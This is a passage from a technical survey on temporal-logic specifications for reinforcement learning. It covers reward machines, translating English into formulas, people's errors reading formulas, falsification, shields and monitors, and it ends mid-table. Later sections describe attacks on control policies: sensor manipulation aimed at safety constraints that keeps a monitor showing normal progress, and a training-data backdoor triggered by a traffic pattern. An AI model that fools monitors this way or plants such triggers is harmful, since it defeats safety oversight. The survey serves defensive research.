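The rule works, but it needs memory of its own. The second machine doesn't record how long the cart has been on the left, so a policy given only the machine's state can't determine how close the run is to ending. For this reason, Gómez Ruiz and colleagues recommend events with short horizons and suggest giving the events' scores to the policy. The formula above, however, has a horizon of 500 steps, the entire run.

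With this approach, the designer also still has to balance rewards. In a motorway simulation, the machine combined penalties for collisions, slow driving and staying out of the right-hand lane, and changing one penalty changed how often the car satisfied the lane requirement. Unlike the machine that Bozkurt and colleagues derive from a formula, this one has no theorem linking the highest return to satisfaction. However, it is easier to read, and a designer can adjust one stage of a task without changing the others.

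### Learning what to remember

Translating a formula into an automaton can be impractical. In the worst case, the size of an LTL automaton grows doubly exponentially with the number of basic statements. Some tasks have no finite automaton because they require counting without a limit.

In November 2026, Brozovich and colleagues proposed an architecture that doesn't need the automaton. A predictor network takes the history of the run as input and estimates the probability that the current policy will still satisfy the specification, which requires tracking how much of the task is complete. The policy, which they call the actor, receives the current state and the predictor's internal features, the numbers that the predictor's last layer uses to compute the probability. Training alternates between the two networks. Each finished run, labelled by whether it satisfied the specification, is a training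 example for the predictor.

The first test used a simulated four-legged robot that had to keep visiting two landmarks, go to a fourth whenever it reached a third, and avoid a danger zone and another robot. Two existing methods received the true state of the automaton, while the new one had to infer it.

| Method | Average reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Actor-predictor | 0.0905 | 0.0027 |
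| CyclER | 0.0724 | 0.0216 |
| LCER | 0.0566 | 0.0328 |

The new method learned most slowly at first because it had no automaton and no intermediate rewards. After training, a linear classifier identified the correct automaton state from the predictor's features in 99.6 percent of cases.

The second task requires counting. The agent must complete errand *a* any number of times and then errand *b* exactly as many times, and its reward is that number. Actor-predictor averaged 7.37. Four of its five training runs reached 9, and the other stopped at 1. CyclER averaged 2.0, although its automaton had 137 states and could count to 15. Two standard algorithms, PPO and GRPO, averaged about 1.

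The predictor may not be the main reason for that gap. Actor-predictor trains its policy with a version of GRPO that weights each run by e^(βR), where R is the reward, so that rare high rewards count for much more. With β = 10 it averaged 7.4, but with β = 1 it averaged 1.0, no better than ordinary GRPO. Brozovich and colleagues don't report results for GRPO with the stronger weighting but no predictor. The type of network also mattered. Replacing Mamba, a recent design for long sequences, with a transformer or an LSTM reduced the average to 0.2 or less.

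The theory behind the method shows that the features can replace the automaton state, but only under a demanding condition: in every environment state, the success probabilities of any two automaton states must differ by more than 4ε, where ε is the predictor's largest error. Early in training, nearly every run fails, so all these probabilities are close to 0 and the predictor can't tell the automaton states apart.

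Deadlines would make the condition harder to meet. A 30-step countdown has 31 possible values, and if each needs its own success probability, ε has to be below 1/120, or about 0.8 percentage points. Brozovich and colleagues tested untimed formulas and counting but not STL deadlines, so it is unclear whether a learned memory could replace the clocks in an STL reward machine.

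## Where specifications come from and whether they say what was meant

Methods that turn a formula into a reward or a memory need a formula to start from. An expert can write it by hand, a program can translate it from English or fit it to example runs, or a person can write a template and fit its numbers to data. If the formula is wrong, a policy can satisfy it in every run and still do the wrong thing.

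### Formulas written by hand

An engineer who writes a formula decides which signals matter, picks thresholds and time limits, and joins the inequalities with operators. Choosing the operators is harder than it looks. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) tested people on LTL, whose main operators STL shares. In one round, 57 students who had attended four lectures on the logic translated short English sentences into formulas and got 47 percent of them wrong. A later group of 11 students did equally badly, and 29 researchers experienced in LTL got 28 percent wrong. The same groups made fewer errors when they explained formulas in English, getting 23, 24 and 15 percent wrong respectively.

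The most common mistake in writing was to leave out "always". Without its outer G, the rule that the cart must return to the centre within three steps becomes

|x| > 1 → F[0,3](|x| ≤ 1)

This formula checks the rule only at time 0. Runs A to D all start at x = 0, where the condition |x| > 1 is false, so they satisfy the formula whatever they do later.

### Translation from English

Requirements usually start as English sentences, and language models are now the most common tool for translating them, according to *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026). Fang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *RESTL*, trained a translator with reinforcement learning. They started with LLaMA 3-8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, and fine-tuned it on pairs of sentences and formulas. The model then wrote several candidate formulas for each sentence,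 and four measures scored them:

- the share of the correct formula's inequalities that the candidate contains
- the similarity between the original sentence and the candidate translated back into English
- how close the candidate's length is to that of the correct formula
- how long a sequence of symbols the candidate shares with the correct formula, in the same order

For each measure, they trained a reward model to predict which of two candidates scores higher, moving from easy examples to harder ones. They then used PPO to train the translator on a weighted sum of the four predictions, with a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned model. They chose the weights by hand, which is the kind of choice that formulas are supposed to replace in robotics. Length has the largest weight, 0.35, but removing it reduced accuracy the least.

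They used two datasets, each with 14,000 pairs for training and 2,000 for testing:

| Translator | Accuracy on STL-DivEn | Accuracy on DeepSTL |
|---|---|---|
| RESTL | 68.4% | 59.9% |
| KGST, the best earlier method | 55.9% | 45.4% |
| LLaMA 3-8B, fine-tuned only | 49.6% | 28.5% |
| GPT-4 | 47.3% | 22.6% |

RESTL's 68 percent accuracy is probably the share of individual symbols it got right, not the share of whole formulas, because Fang and colleagues describe accuracy as a match between symbols. RESTL's BLEU score, which compares short runs of symbols and is 1 for a perfect match, was only 0.33 on STL-DivEn. It should have been much higher if two-thirds of the formulas were perfect. In a sample of 100 formulas, RESTL made 18 errors in numbers, 15 in operators, 6 in inequalities and 14 of redundancy.

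Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonSTL*, gave a model with 4 billion parameters tools for converting units and durations and for doing arithmetic. With these, "within half an hour", "10,000 ft" and "200 knots" can become

F[0,1800]( altitude > 3048 and speed ≥ 102.89 )

in seconds, metres and metres per second. On DeepSTL, a version without the tools matched the entire reference formula in 81 percent of cases, against 66 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. On a new benchmark with physical units and realistic signals, the version with tools matched only 51 percent of the English examples.

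Strict matching makes general-purpose models look worse than they are. Claude Opus 4.7 matched 26 percent of the new benchmark's English references, but when people checked 100 translations for meaning, it got 53 right, the same number as ReasonSTL. Nearly half the translations still had the wrong meaning. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) adds that near-perfect results on older LTL benchmarks measure only whether a translator gets the logic right, not whether it can connect the words to the right signals in a new setting.

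### Learning from example runs

Someone who can't write a formula may still recognise a good run. A program can then search for a formula that accepts the good examples and rejects the bad ones, but many formulas will usually fit. Suppose a person accepts run A of the cart and rejects run D. Both "x ≥ 3 at some time up to 6" and "x ≥ 3 at time 3" fit these answers. Only the first accepts run B, so asking the person about B settles which of the two they meant.

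*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) automates this kind of question for sequences of events. In its example, the user first accepts a run with a pickup followed by a delivery and rejects one in which both happen at once. The program then repeatedly compares its current formula with others that fit the user's answers, and has the user judge a run that satisfies one formula but not another. It can restrict its questions to runs that could really happen.

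Demonstrations can also help when the formulas already exist. In *Learning from Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic*, Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis (2021) used hand-written formulas to rank imperfect demonstrations and built a reward from the ranking. In grid worlds and standard simulated environments, their method outperformed maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, an established way to infer a reward from demonstrations alone.

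A later version of the method, in *Signal Temporal Logic-Guided Apprenticeship Learning* (Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis, 2023), also infers how much weight each formula should get. It computes a robustness score for each demonstration on every formula, then draws a graph with an arrow from each higher-scoring formula to each lower-scoring one. Formulas with fewer others above them in the graph get more weight. If a single demonstration scores 3, 0 and 1 on three formulas, their weights are about 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24, and the demonstration's weighted total is 2.24. With several demonstrations, the method combines their graphs before computing the weights. It then ranks the demonstrations by their totals and gives higher rewards to the states in better ones.

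These weights rest on the assumption that people do best at what matters most to them, though they may simply do best at what is easiest. The training objective adds up a run's scores and, to discourage lopsided behaviour, subtracts λ times the sum of the differences between every pair of them. The scores {3, 0, 1} and {2, 1, 1} both add up to 4, but with λ = 0.5 the first run gets 1 and the second gets 3. But if λ is above 0.5, a run that fails all three formulas by 1 scores higher than a run that fails only two by 1 and satisfies the third by 2.

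### Templates with numbers from data

Parametric STL lets an expert write the structure of a formula and leave some of its numbers open. In the template

F[0,τ](x ≥ c)

the parameters are the deadline τ and the threshold c. Both are monotone, which means that increasing one can change the verdict in only one direction. A larger c makes the formula harder to satisfy, and a larger τ makes it easier.

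Monotone parameters are easy to fit because a program can repeatedly halve the range in which the verdict changes. If c lies between 0 and 8 and τ is fixed at 6, ten checks on run A locate the limit of 3.5 to within 0.01. If both c and τ are unknown, no single pair of values is tightest. Run A reaches 1 by time 1, 2 by time 2 and 3.5 by time 3, so someone has to choose between an earlier deadline and a higher threshold. Some parameters are not monotone. For example, run A satisfies G[7,11](c ≤ x ≤ c + 1) when c is between −1 and 0 but fails when c is lower or higher.

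Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Gait-Aware Quadruped Locomotion with Temporal Logic Specifications*, used templates to teach a simulated four-legged robot, Google's Barkour, to change gait with speed:

- Up to 0.7 m/s, it should use a walking-trot, in which diagonal pairs of legs move together and at least three feet are regularly on the ground.
- From 0.7 to 1.7 m/s, it should trot, with a diagonal pair supporting it most of the time.
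- Above 1.7 m/s, it should bound, with the front legs landing together and then the hind legs, and with moments when no foot touches the ground.

The templates apply to the last 30 control steps, or 0.6 seconds. One trot template sets a minimum share of that time with exactly two feet on the ground. The bound templates require some time in the air and at least one landing by each pair of legs, and they limit diagonal support so that a trot doesn't count as a bound. Other templates cover torque, tilt, height and the commanded speed.

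The numbers came from 50 reference runs per gait, produced by three specialised policies. Atasever and colleagues set upper limits on errors at a high percentile, such as the 99th, and lower limits at a low percentile. Even these limits can be strict under "always". If each sample independently had a 1 percent chance of exceeding the limit, about 27 percent of windows with 31 samples would contain a violation. Real errors tend to cluster, which would lower that figure.

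They then trained a single policy with PPO, using smoothed scores for safety, speed and gait, minus a penalty for effort. They compared it with three other policies in 20 runs at each speed. A run succeeded if its average speed was within 15 percent of the commanded speed.

| Commanded speed | Expert's templates | GPT-5.5's templates | Hand-tuned reward | Reward code by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
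| 0.3 to 1.6 m/s | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.9 m/s | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 2.0 m/s | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2.1 m/s | 70% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Only the expert's templates consistently produced the intended gaits. At 1.9 m/s, the policy with the hand-tuned reward maintained the speed but didn't bound. The policy trained on the expert's templates did bound at that speed, although the reference runs for bounding reached only 1.8 m/s. This policy was less reliable at changing gait. With a 10-step window, it switched from trot to bound in 50 to 90 percent of runs but from bound to trot in at most 10 percent. With a 20-step window, it switched from bound to trot in at least 85 percent of runs but from trot to bound in at most 30 percent.

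All the tests took place in simulation. Atasever and colleagues judged the gaits by watching videos, although satisfaction rates for the gait templates would have been more objective.

In their follow-up, *From LLM-Generated Specifications to Learned Quadruped Locomotion* (Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues, 2026), two language models proposed the templates, and the numbers in them again came from reference runs. The method discarded any formula whose median score on the reference runs was negative. This catches requirements that are much too strict, but not ones that are too loose or missing. When the prompt didn't prescribe a gait, GPT-5.5's templates led to a policy that followed every commanded speed but used a bound-like gait even at 0.3 m/s.

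### Small formulas that go wrong

The rule "whenever a pedestrian appears, stop within 3 seconds" holds in any run without a pedestrian, so a high satisfaction rate can hide failures. Suppose pedestrians appear in 4 of 100 test runs and the car stops in time in 2 of them. The satisfaction rate is 98 percent, although the car failed in half the runs where a pedestrian appeared. Adding "eventually a pedestrian appears" to the formula would wrongly fail the car on empty roads. It is better to report how often pedestrians appeared and how often the car then stopped in time. If the policy can influence whether the rule's trigger occurs, training may also teach it to avoid the trigger instead of responding correctly.

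**"Always eventually" and "eventually always".** G F *home* requires the cart to keep coming home, while F G *home* requires it to stay home from some point on. A cart that shuttles between 0 and 4 forever satisfies the first and violates the second. Some of the people Greenman and colleagues tested thought "eventually always red" meant that the red light had to stay on from the first time it came on. The formula also allows the light to go on and off before it stays on for good.

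On a recorded run, the two formulas are equivalent if their operators extend to the end of the recording. Both then hold exactly when the cart is home at the last step, and they have the same robustness score. The formulas differ again when their operators have time windows, as in the circuit requirement for a calm stretch after a trigger signal.

**Missing conjuncts.** Run C passed the first formula for the cart because that formula left out "in one smooth move". A missing requirement like this makes a formula too loose, while a missing condition in a trigger makes it too strict. In an example from Fang and colleagues, the rear brake should act if the radar detects an obstacle and the car is in reverse. The fine-tuned LLaMA model left out the reverse-gear condition, so its formula required the rear brake to act even when the car was driving forwards.

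Thresholds can be too tight. A speed limit of 1 per step would reject runs A and B, whose largest step is 1.5. A limit of 0.4 would make the task impossible, because the cart could get only to 2.4 by time 6. The best possible score would then be about −0.09, which could be mistaken for the score of a policy that needs more training.

An unnecessary requirement can have the same effect. In another of Fang and colleagues' examples, the temperature should rise above 30 degrees at some time between 2 and 4 hours. The model's formula also required it to stay above 30 throughout that period. They list this as redundancy, but the added requirement changes the meaning.

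### How well people read formulas

People often justify formal specifications by saying that humans can read them. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this claim about temporal logic, none of which had tested it with people other than the authors. They then ran a test with 62 adults, 13 of them familiar with formal methods, from a volunteer pool open to the public and from formal methods research groups.

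Participants saw a capture-the-flag map and an STL formula that constrained the blue team's movements. They had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the formula would win. If not, they had to say whether a losing plan could satisfy it or no plan could. Each person judged 30 cases.

Participants were right in 45 percent of cases on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Half of the formulas were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50 percent. They tended to answer "valid", perhaps because they stopped looking once they had found a winning plan, so they were usually right about valid formulas and usually wrong about formulas that allowed a loss.

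Familiarity with formal methods helped only a little, and the people who had it were equally confident whether they were right or wrong. Participants preferred formulas written in English words to symbols or decision trees, but the format did not significantly affect their accuracy.

Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, tested whether people do better if they have to work through examples. They recruited 55 participants for a similar game, but with only two possible answers. A control group just answered. Two other groups had to draw three winning trajectories before answering "valid", or one losing trajectory before answering "invalid". For one of these groups, software also checked whether each trajectory satisfied the formula.

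| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No drawing | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not significant. With two possible answers, guessing would give 50 percent, so the overall accuracy of 65 percent, though higher than in the earlier study, doesn't show an improvement. Of the trajectories that people drew without feedback, 34 percent didn't satisfy the formula. But when a formula was invalid, people who answered wrongly were more likely to have drawn trajectories that satisfied it. They had drawn trajectories that won, when they needed one that lost to see that the formula was invalid.

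Longer training might help more than a single session. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) presents a free online tutor whose wrong answer choices are based on known misconceptions. When a learner picks one, the tutor shows a run on which that formula and the correct one differ. By April 2025, about 254 users had answered 2,261 questions and got 23 percent wrong, though that error rate doesn't show whether users improve. The most common mistake was again a missing "always". Other aids include ltl2timeline, which draws a formula as a timeline, and *Tempus fugit* (2026), a game whose spells are formulas. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) recommends ltl2timeline for checking translations.

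### Finding the errors

Supporters of formal specifications can accept these results and still argue that errors are easier to find in a formula than in a tuned reward, through inspection, sampling and automatic checks. The studies by Siu and Hurley give little evidence that inspection alone is enough, at least for judging what a formula allows in every possible run.

Sampling is easier for people, because they only have to judge one run at a time. A program generates runs that satisfy the formula, and a person looks for an unacceptable one. For the cart's first formula, random sampling would quickly produce jerky runs like C, because few random sequences are smooth. Hurley and colleagues suggest showing people a varied set of runs that only just satisfy the formula, since these are likely to include edge cases. They didn't test this, and people in their experiment had to think of the runs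 themselves.

Examining only the runs that satisfy a formula can't show that the formula is too strict, because the good runs it rejects are not among them. Finding this error requires known good runs, such as the reference runs in the gait study, or samples that narrowly violate the formula. Automatic checks can find other errors. A program can test whether any run satisfies the formula and whether the formula's trigger ever occurs. For LTL, it can also decide whether two formulas are equivalent and, if they aren't, produce a run that satisfies only one of them.

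A designer can also read a reward function and compute it for sample runs, but a reward sets no threshold for acceptable behaviour, so the designer has to compare runs to find errors. Even a correct ranking of the samples doesn't show which behaviour training will find, and changing a weight to correct one comparison can make others wrong. A formula classifies each run as acceptable or unacceptable, so one misclassified run proves an error, and the scores of the formula's parts show which requirement to correct. But if a requirement is missing, no score identifies it, and somebody still has to recognise the bad run.

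## Testing policies against a specification, and attacks aimed at one

Engineers still have to check whether a trained policy satisfies a formula, even when the formula expresses exactly what its author meant. Software can use the formula to judge any run automatically, which lets engineers search for failures, work out how often they happen, and intervene when one is about to happen. An attacker can also use the formula as a description of what to break.

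### Searching for a violation

Falsification is the search for conditions under which a system violates its specification. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) defines the problem as using a simulator to find a starting state and a permitted input signal that together produce a trajectory violating an STL formula. In a standard benchmark, a car with an automatic transmission starts at rest and the tester searches over throttle and brake inputs. Testers often simplify the search by choosing an input's values at a few evenly spaced times and interpolating between them.

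A learned policy sets its own throttle, so a test varies conditions outside the policy's control, such as the starting position, the wind or other vehicles. The robustness score guides the search for these conditions. According to *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), the tester minimises the score and stops as soon as it becomes negative.

Suppose the cart can start anywhere from −1 to 1 and its policy always makes the same moves as in run A, so the whole run shifts with the start. From 0, the cart scores 0.5 on φ. From −0.2 it scores 0.3 and from −0.4 it scores 0.1, so the search continues in that direction. From −0.6 it scores −0.1, because it reaches only 2.9. A yes-or-no check would have given the search no direction, since the first three runs all pass.

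The same search can miss the failure if it begins at 0.4. The score then falls as the cart's starting position moves right, because the cart finishes further from zero. The search ends at 1, where the score is 0 and the cart still just satisfies φ. Falsifiers therefore usually combine local search with wider exploration. One of them, FalsifyAI, measures how much of the controller's neural network the tests have activated so far and uses this to decide where to search next.

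The searcher can itself be a reinforcement learning agent, as in *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018). It can also be used to train policies. In *Falsification-Based Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Nair and Althoff (2020) trained policies against a falsifier, and in tests these policies violated the safety specification less often than policies trained with no adversary or with a neural network as the adversary. The falsifier didn't need a separate reward function, because the formula already provided a way to rank its attempts.

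One violation proves that a policy can fail, but a search may find none even when violations exist. According to Manganaris and colleagues, falsification gives weaker guarantees than verification, but it needs fewer assumptions about the network and the system, and it scales better to realistic robots.

### Exact probabilities on small models

Model checking covers every possible run of a model. A program begins at the starting state, looks up the policy's action, adds every state that could follow, and repeats this for each new state until it finds no more. Because the policy fixes the action in each state, the result is a network of states linked by transition probabilities, from which the program can compute the exact probability that a run satisfies a formula.

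For example, suppose a robot needs three successful moves to reach its goal, and each attempted move fails with probability 0.1 and leaves the robot where it was. We can calculate, without running any tests, that the policy satisfies F[0,5] *goal*, meaning the robot reaches the goal within five steps, with probability 0.991. The probability of reaching it within three steps is 0.729.

Model checking is hard to apply to large problems because each extra variable multiplies the number of states, and the program can run out of memory. *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies via Model Checking* (Gross, Simão and colleagues, 2022) applies it to tasks such as a taxi on a small grid, with at most ten units of fuel and two passengers to deliver. Its results are exact only for the model, so they are wrong to the extent that the model differs from the real system.

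### What 300 successful runs show

For larger systems, testers run the policy many times and count the violations. Suppose 300 runs produce none. If the true violation rate is p, the chance of this result is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

A policy that fails in 1 percent of runs has a 4.9 percent chance of passing all 300 tests, so if a policy passes them all, we can say with 95 percent confidence that its violation rate is below about 1 percent. After n runs without a violation, the upper limit at this confidence is approximately 3/n, so lowering it to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 such runs. A single violation in 300 runs raises the limit from 1.0 to about 1.6 percent.

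The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and that their starting conditions are as varied as those the policy will face in use. It also assumes that nobody picked the policy because it did well on these runs. Runs from a falsifier don't count towards the 300, because a falsifier searches for difficult cases.

If a policy always fails in one corner of its starting conditions, and 0.5 percent of random runs start there, then a test of 300 random runs has a 22 percent chance of missing the failure. A falsifier may find that corner quickly, but it doesn't measure how often runs start there, which random testing can estimate.

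### Monitors and shields

A monitor evaluates the formula while the policy runs. The simplest kind reports a violation after it happens. A predictive monitor also forecasts the next part of the trajectory so it can raise an alarm earlier. Someone can then stop the policy, or a shield can replace the policy's action with a safer one.

**A shield for the F-16 throttle.** Beirami and Islam built a predictive shield for their simulated F-16, whose airspeed had to stay close to the commanded value at the end of a run. They trained the policy on an ordinary tracking reward, so only the shield used the formula. It relies on conformal prediction, which turns past forecasting errors into a range for the next forecast:

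1. Record runs of the policy under normal conditions.
2. Fit a simple linear model that predicts the airspeed 0.1 seconds ahead.
3. Measure the model's errors on data that were not used to fit it.
4. Find the error size q that 70 percent of those errors stay below.

The next airspeed then lies within q of the forecast with at least 70 percent probability. This holds for any distribution of errors, provided the new situations resemble the recorded ones. During a flight, the shield looks six steps ahead and computes the worst score within the forecast range for each possible throttle setting. It applies a setting that keeps the worst score positive if there is one, and otherwise the setting with the highest worst score.

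Beirami and Islam compared this shield with the bare policy and with a simple filter that limits how fast the throttle can change. They call the filter an STL shield, although its rule doesn't use the formula. The table gives satisfaction rates over 20 runs:

| Disturbances | Permitted error | Policy alone | Rate limiter | Conformal shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% for the last 10 s | 100% | 100% | 100% |
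| Mild | 4% for the last 8 s | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Moderate | 3% for the last 6 s | 90% | 95% | 100% |
| Strong | 2% for the last 5 s | 60% | 75% | 95% |

The strong disturbances included a different aerodynamic model, a cap on the throttle, noise, delay and a sudden change in the commanded speed. The requirement also gets stricter from row to row, so the table can't show how much of the decline came from the disturbances.

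Twenty runs are too few to pin down a violation rate, since even 20 successes out of 20 are compatible with a rate of up to 14 percent. In the last row, the gap between the conformal shield and the bare policy is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.02 on Fisher's exact test), but the gap between the two filters could well be (p = 0.18). The conformal shield also slowed the aircraft's response in normal conditions. After a change of commanded speed, the aircraft took 6.3 seconds to settle with the shield and 2.3 seconds without it.

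The 95 percent satisfaction rate is an encouraging experimental result, but the theory doesn't guarantee it. The 70 percent guarantee applies to a single forecast, and if the errors were independent, all six forecasts in a row would fall within their ranges only 12 percent of the time. The shield also learned its error range in normal conditions. Conformal prediction can allow for changed conditions by widening the range, but only if someone can put a limit on how much the conditions will change.

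**A shield for moving targets.** In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* (Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray, 2026), the shield works during training too. A robot that learns by trial and error may have to get back to a charger in time on every run, including the early ones when its policy is still poor. The shield keeps track of the robot's spare time:

spare time = time left − (worst-case distance to the target) / (robot's top speed − largest disturbance)

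The worst-case distance assumes that the target moves away at top speed for all the time left. Suppose a charger is 30 metres away and can move at 0.5 metres per second, and the robot has 40 seconds to reach it. The robot can drive at 2.5 metres per second, but disturbances can slow it to 2. The worst-case distance is 30 + 0.5 × 40 = 50 metres, which takes 25 seconds to cover at the slower speed, so the robot has 15 seconds to spare. When there are several targets, the shield chooses a workable order for them and tracks the tightest deadline.

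While there is plenty of spare time, the policy can do nearly anything. As the spare time runs down, the shield adds the smallest correction to the policy's action that keeps the spare time b from falling too quickly:

rate of change of b ≥ −γb − ε

Here γ is a positive constant, and ε is an allowance for moments when the robot can't move fast enough to meet the condition with ε = 0. If b drops to −ε/γ, the right-hand side becomes zero and b can't fall any further, so the robot is late by at most ε/γ. However, the shield makes ε as large as it needs to be at each step, so the bound is loose for a robot that has fallen far behind.

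Yüksel and colleagues tested two requirements in simulation. In the simpler one, the robot had to visit either of two moving chargers at least once in every 90 steps:

G[0,210] F[0,90]( charger₁ or charger₂ )

It did so in 99.56 percent of all runs during training. The harder requirement involved a charger and two randomly moving targets, and the robot had to reach each target within a set time window and stay there for 10 steps. The robot satisfied this requirement in 95.2 percent of training runs, and the violations were mostly late arrivals. Both robots earned less task reward than an unconstrained one because they had to keep leaving the rewarded area.

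The guarantee assumes that the robot can move in any direction immediately, without first turning or building up speed. It also assumes that the shield has the targets' positions, their maximum speeds and a limit on the size of the disturbances, and that every run begins in a state from which the task is possible. The guarantee applies to the policy and shield together, so the shield has to stay on after training.

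### Equal scores, unequal resistance to attack

The tests so far cover failures that arise by chance. Adversarial robustness is resistance to deliberate manipulation, such as false sensor readings. A positive robustness score doesn't measure that resistance.

Suppose two policies both produce run A. One brakes when the cart's position reads at least 3.5, and the other when it reads at least 3. In run A the cart moves from 2 straight to 3.5, so both brake at the same moment and both score 0.5. If someone then makes the sensor read 0.1 too low, it shows 3.4 when the cart is at 3.5. The second policy still brakes, but the first keeps accelerating. If its next step is 2, the cart reaches 5.5 and breaks the limit of 5.

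The score measures the margin on the observed trajectory. It guarantees that other trajectories close to run A also satisfy φ, but not that the policy will stay close to run A when its inputs change. Here an error of 0.1 in the reading moved the cart by 2. Measuring adversarial robustness requires testing the policy under manipulation or analysing how it responds to changed inputs.

### What an attacker might aim for

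Most research on attacks against reinforcement learning policies assumes that the attacker wants to lower the victim's total reward, but lost reward is a poor measure of danger. *RAT* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that collects coins near a bomb. An attack that lowers the reward leads the robot away from the coins, but the robot does more harm if it walks into the bomb. Gross and colleagues note that total reward can't distinguish a taxi that never picks up its passenger from one that picks the passenger up and never arrives.

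Using a formula's overall score as the reward doesn't solve the problem. A cart that never moves scores −3 on φ, while a cart that breaks the limit by going to 5.1 and then returns home scores −0.1. An attacker seeking the lowest score would therefore keep the cart still, which is probably its safest behaviour.

Other attacks try to steer the victim to a chosen state or make it copy the actions of a chosen policy. They are more precise, but as rigid as exact trajectory matching. If the target policy breaks the cart's limit at time 4, a run that breaks it at time 5 counts as a poor copy, even though it does the same damage. Somebody also has to supply a good target policy, which Bai and colleagues consider a serious obstacle in practice.

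RAT uses human preferences to specify the behaviour an attacker wants. People compare short clips of behaviour and say which is closer to that goal. A target policy learns from these comparisons while the attack is being trained, so nobody has to provide one in advance. RAT had the highest success rate in seven of eight tests on simulated robotic tasks, succeeding 76 to 99 percent of the time in those seven. In the eighth, it succeeded 72.5 percent of the time, against 99 percent for the best alternative. Preferences can describe behaviour that is hard to put into a formula, but they don't give a defender a written criterion to test against.

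**A temporal property.** Gross and colleagues state the goal as a formula, such as "the taxi eventually runs out of fuel with a passenger on board". They measure an attack by how much it changes the formula's probability, which they compute exactly by model checking. The table shows the increase in the probability of each harm:

| Harm | Worst possible attack on one input | Attack chosen for this harm | General attack on all inputs |
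|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi drives on forever with its second passenger | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Taxi runs out of fuel with a passenger | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Collision within 100 steps | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.87 |
| Power blackout within 100 steps | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.98 |
| Trading agent goes bankrupt | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0 |

General disruption was enough to cause collisions and blackouts, but it failed on the two taxi harms in the table, which require the taxi to first do something correctly, such as pick up a passenger. A temporal formula is most useful to an attacker when the harm depends on a sequence of events.

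The same method gives defenders a definition of adversarial robustness. A policy is (ε, α)-robust for a property if no change of at most ε to a given input can shift the property's probability by more than α. To check this, the program allows every action that such a change could cause in each state and computes the worst resulting probability. The checks took between 2 and 65 seconds on these small models.

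### Attacks on the safety part of a formula

Jiang, Liu and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, studied policies trained on formulas of the form

F *goal* and G *safe*

Before the policy reaches the goal, the goal part of the formula has a negative score and the safety part a positive one, so the overall score, which is the minimum of the two, depends only on the goal. An attack that lowers the overall score then works against the goal and can do so without affecting safety. Jiang and colleagues instead aimed their attack at the safety part alone. Their attacker knows the formula and can make small changes to every sensor reading.

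They tested four simulated systems with 500 runs each. Without an attack, the policies violated safety in less than 2 percent of runs. The table gives the violation rates for the largest changes they allowed:

| System | Safety attack, full knowledge | Safety attack, no access to policy or dynamics | Best of three general attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot avoiding hazards | 74.6% | 38.6% | 11.4% |
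| Car on a circular track | 90.4% | 19.2% | 16.8% |
| Electric motor | 46.0% | 22.4% | 21.2% |
| Bicycle | 46.2% | 28.8% | 23.0% |

The general attacks also had no access to the policy, so the fair comparison is between the last two columns. The safety attack is clearly stronger for the point robot, but the differences for the car and the motor are small enough to be due to chance. In all four cases, knowledge of the system mattered more than the choice of goal. With full knowledge, even the smallest changes tested raised the car's violation rate to 23.2 percent.

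Jiang and colleagues also attacked policies trained with four standard constrained methods that don't use STL. Those policies were about as vulnerable as the STL policy in the point robot's task and less vulnerable in the car's. An earlier attack, which tries to raise the safety cost directly without temporal logic, beat the limited-knowledge safety attack on all eight combinations of method and task at the largest change. Attackers apparently benefit from having a goal that concerns safety, whether or not it is written as a formula.

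Attacking the reward works well when reward and safety coincide, as in a pole-balancing task, where a fall is bad for both. At one attack strength, the reward-lowering attack cut the satisfaction rate to 0, while the safety attack cut it only to 54 percent.

The attacks were designed so that the goal's score, computed from the false readings, was never lower than before. A monitor that tracked only this score would show normal or improved progress, even though the point robot reached its goal in only 19.6 percent of runs under the strongest attack.

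A safety score can mislead in the same way. Suppose the cart is programmed to stop at 4.9, just below its limit of 5, and the sensor reads 0.2 too low. The cart stops when the reading is 4.9, so the observed score for G(x ≤ 5) is 0.1, but the cart is really at 5.1 and the true score is −0.1. By the margin property, this can't happen if the observed score is larger than the largest possible sensor error.

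### A traffic pattern that triggers a failure

An attacker may also tamper with the training data to plant a backdoor, so that the trained policy behaves normally until it meets a particular trigger. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2025) uses signal temporal logic to define triggers for simulated self-driving cars. The formulas describe how surrounding vehicles move, such as two cars overtaking at the same time, one on each side. When this happens, the victim suddenly turns left or brakes.

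The table shows how often the car failed to reach its destination safely, over 100 runs each:

| Route | Clean policy | Backdoored policy, no trigger | Backdoored policy, two cars overtake together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0% | 0% | 100% |
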